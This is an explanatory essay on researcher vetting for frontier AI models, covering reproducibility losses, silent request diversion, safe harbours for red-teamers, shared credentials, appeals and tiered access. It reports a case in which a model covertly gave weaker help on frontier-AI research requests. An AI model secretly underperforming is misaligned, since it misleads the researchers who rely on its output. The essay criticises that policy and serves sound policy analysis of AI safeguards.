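- 34.3% used at least one version that was no longer available at all.
- In 1,348 papers, every closed model from these three companies had been shut down.

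Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave the exact version, so even a reader with access to the right company's models may not know which one to run. Dong and colleagues also cite an attempt to reproduce 85 studies that used OpenAI models, none of which could be fully reproduced.

Companies retire models mainly because keeping them running costs money, so vetting didn't cause these losses. But vetting does prevent a reader without approval from repeating an experiment on Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber, even while the company still offers the model. A reviewer who doubts the result may have to rely on another approved group to check it.

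Diversions can also change a result without anyone noticing. Suppose a researcher gives Fable 1,000 science questions and the filter sends 100 of them to Opus. Fable answers 80% of its questions correctly and Opus answers 50%, so the combined score is 77%. If the company then improves the filter so that it diverts only 15, and Fable also gets 80% of the extra questions right, the score rises to almost 80%, although neither model has changed. Leaving out the diverted questions doesn't solve the problem, because they are likely to come from the most sensitive subjects.

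In June 2026, Fable 5 could give weaker help without telling the user. Its system card disclosed that the model would do this when it recognised requests aimed at developing frontier language models. An AI researcher could have unknowingly published results from a deliberately weakened model and attributed its poor performance to a lack of ability. Dent (2026), in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, reported the company's reversal on 11 June.

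Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a safeguard they can see. The company said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. It called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and that API users would get a reason. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the restriction dropped completely. According to Silicon Canals, Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that a silent limit widens the gap between Anthropic's own researchers, who work without it, and everyone else.

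Researchers can now detect when a request is diverted to another model if they keep the right records. IntuitionLabs recommends logging the exact model, the time of each request, and whether the answer was a refusal or came from a substitute model. The API reports a refusal as a successful request, so a script that looks only for errors will miss it. In the Claude app, users can turn off automatic switching so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead.

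Even with perfect records, researchers may not get the same answer twice. Newer Claude models no longer accept temperature, a setting that researchers used to reduce random variation. IntuitionLabs cites an experiment with 480 data-analysis runs in which some estimates led to different conclusions even at a temperature of zero. Researchers therefore need to repeat important runs with or without vetting.

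### A safe harbour for researchers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow a company's rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise them legal protection under a legal safe harbour and protect their accounts from suspension under a technical one. Good faith means researchers try not to harm anyone and use what they learn mainly to improve safety. The idea comes from computer security, and in 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidance against charging people for good-faith security research.

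The legal promise carries little risk, because the filters stay in place and the company can still close an account. It would reduce the fear of a lawsuit, but researchers could still lose their access. Protecting accounts is harder, since someone planning an attack could also claim to be doing research. Longpre and colleagues suggested two ways around this:

- **Delegation:** A trusted university or nonprofit decides which researchers' accounts get protection. This takes the choice away from the company, but it can leave out people without an institution.
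- **Recourse:** The company can still suspend a researcher, but it must offer a transparent way to restore an account suspended over legitimate research. This leaves the company able to stop an attack, though the researcher loses time.

Recourse is the easier one to introduce, because it doesn't require the company to recognise good faith in advance.

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and a larger group, proposed that researchers report AI flaws on a standard form, so that companies could reproduce and sort them more easily. It also called on companies to accept reports on a broad range of flaws, with a legal safe harbour, and to help build a system for passing reports to everyone affected. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so telling only one company can leave the others exposed. The main risk of sharing reports is that a leak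 could help attackers before anyone has fixed the flaw.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI offers limited recourse by letting researchers appeal if it suspends them over red-teaming. Anthropic can exempt close collaborators and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In May 2025 it asked experienced testers to attack its new defences, but *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes that project as invitation-only.

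Anthropic has a separate bug bounty programme, open to good-faith researchers, for flaws in its computer systems rather than its models. By May 2026 Anthropic had also moved its general vulnerability reports to that programme. None of these measures includes a general promise to outsiders who break the usage policy while studying, say, bias or privacy.

### Independent vetting and shared credentials

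An independent vetting body could reduce favouritism and give critical researchers a fairer chance of access. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that decisions about releasing powerful models are "more than one company's responsibility", and the same is true of decisions about who gets to use them. The EU has tried independent vetting for access to platform data, but its national authorities had approved nobody by mid-September 2026.

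Independent vetting could therefore leave researchers with no decision instead of an unfair one. A cheaper option would be to let the companies make the first decisions and have an outside body hear appeals. That body would have fewer cases, and it would notice if a company kept rejecting its own critics.

Credentials that several companies accept would save researchers from proving the same things repeatedly. Anthropic already accepts certificates from outside organisations for its Red Team tier, and Britain's accreditation for government data belongs to the researcher. But although OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks, neither accepts the other's approval.

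Sharing credentials also makes each mistake more important. Suppose three companies each have a 20% chance of wrongly admitting a fraudster and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing an honest researcher. Compare separate, independent checks with one credential that all three accept:

| Outcome | Separate checks | One shared credential |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster gets into at least one company | 49% | 20% |
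| The fraudster gets into all three | 0.8% | 20% |
| The honest researcher is shut out everywhere | 0.1% | 10% |

A shared credential protects better than separate vetting by each company against a fraudster who needs only one model, but an honest researcher who is wrongly denied the credential has no other way to get access. Companies could reduce this problem by accepting the credential as sufficient proof without requiring it, although a rejected fraudster could then also apply without it.

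### Reasons, appeals and deadlines

The easiest reform would be to give a standard reason for each refusal. A reviewer could choose from a short list of reasons, such as "we couldn't confirm your affiliation" or "the topic is outside this programme". The EU's regulators already give reasons, and Anthropic now does so when the Fable API blocks a request.

Companies can explain problems with an applicant's documents or scope but keep their fraud signals secret to avoid helping fraudsters. An applicant suspected of fraud would get only a general answer, but could ask a different reviewer to look again. Appeals take staff time, and fraudsters can use them too, so one appeal per application would be a reasonable limit.

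Fixed deadlines make waits easier to plan around, but they don't increase the number of applications staff can review. If 100 applications arrive each week and staff can review 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, the backlog is 200 applications, and a new applicant waits two and a half weeks before anyone opens the file. A strict deadline would then push reviewers to approve people carelessly or refuse them without reading their full applications.

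Anthropic's Red Team reviews are taking longer than its target. Anthropic gives applicants a lower tier of access while they wait, which makes the delay less harmful to them without rushing the decision.

### Approval statistics

Publishing the number of applications, approvals and refusals would show whether a programme favours large companies or rich countries, though it wouldn't directly help individual applicants. Publishing median waiting times would help people decide when to apply. The European Commission has published how many applications its system received.

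If a tier is very small, the figures could reveal which organisations have access to the most sensitive models, so a company might have to combine figures from several tiers or years. A company could also improve its approval rate by discouraging weak applications, which would make the programme look more open than it is. Reporting how many people start an application and don't finish it would make this harder to hide.

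### Checks scaled to risk

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes stricter checks for more capable and dangerous systems. People could use deliberately limited learning tools anonymously. Research models would require registration and an identity check, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations for approved purposes. The proposal warns against giving everyone unrestricted access to each new capability, and against using worries about frontier systems to justify locking down systems that pose little risk.

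Scaling vetting to risk saves time for people with low-risk projects, and Anthropic and OpenAI already do this with their cybersecurity tiers. For outside evaluations, Charnock and colleagues match levels of access to the requirements in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so that evaluators and companies can agree on what access a test needs.

Attackers may respond by entering at the lowest tier and splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking parts. Catching this requires monitoring the whole series of requests, ideally across accounts.

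The current tiers also use the type of applicant as a rough measure of risk. A careful individual can't get permission to write an exploit for a single authorised test, while an approved company can let up to 75 people do so. An AI developer could instead give individuals temporary access to test one named system with its owner's written permission. Someone would have to check that permission each time, so this would suit an occasional two-week test better than daily work.
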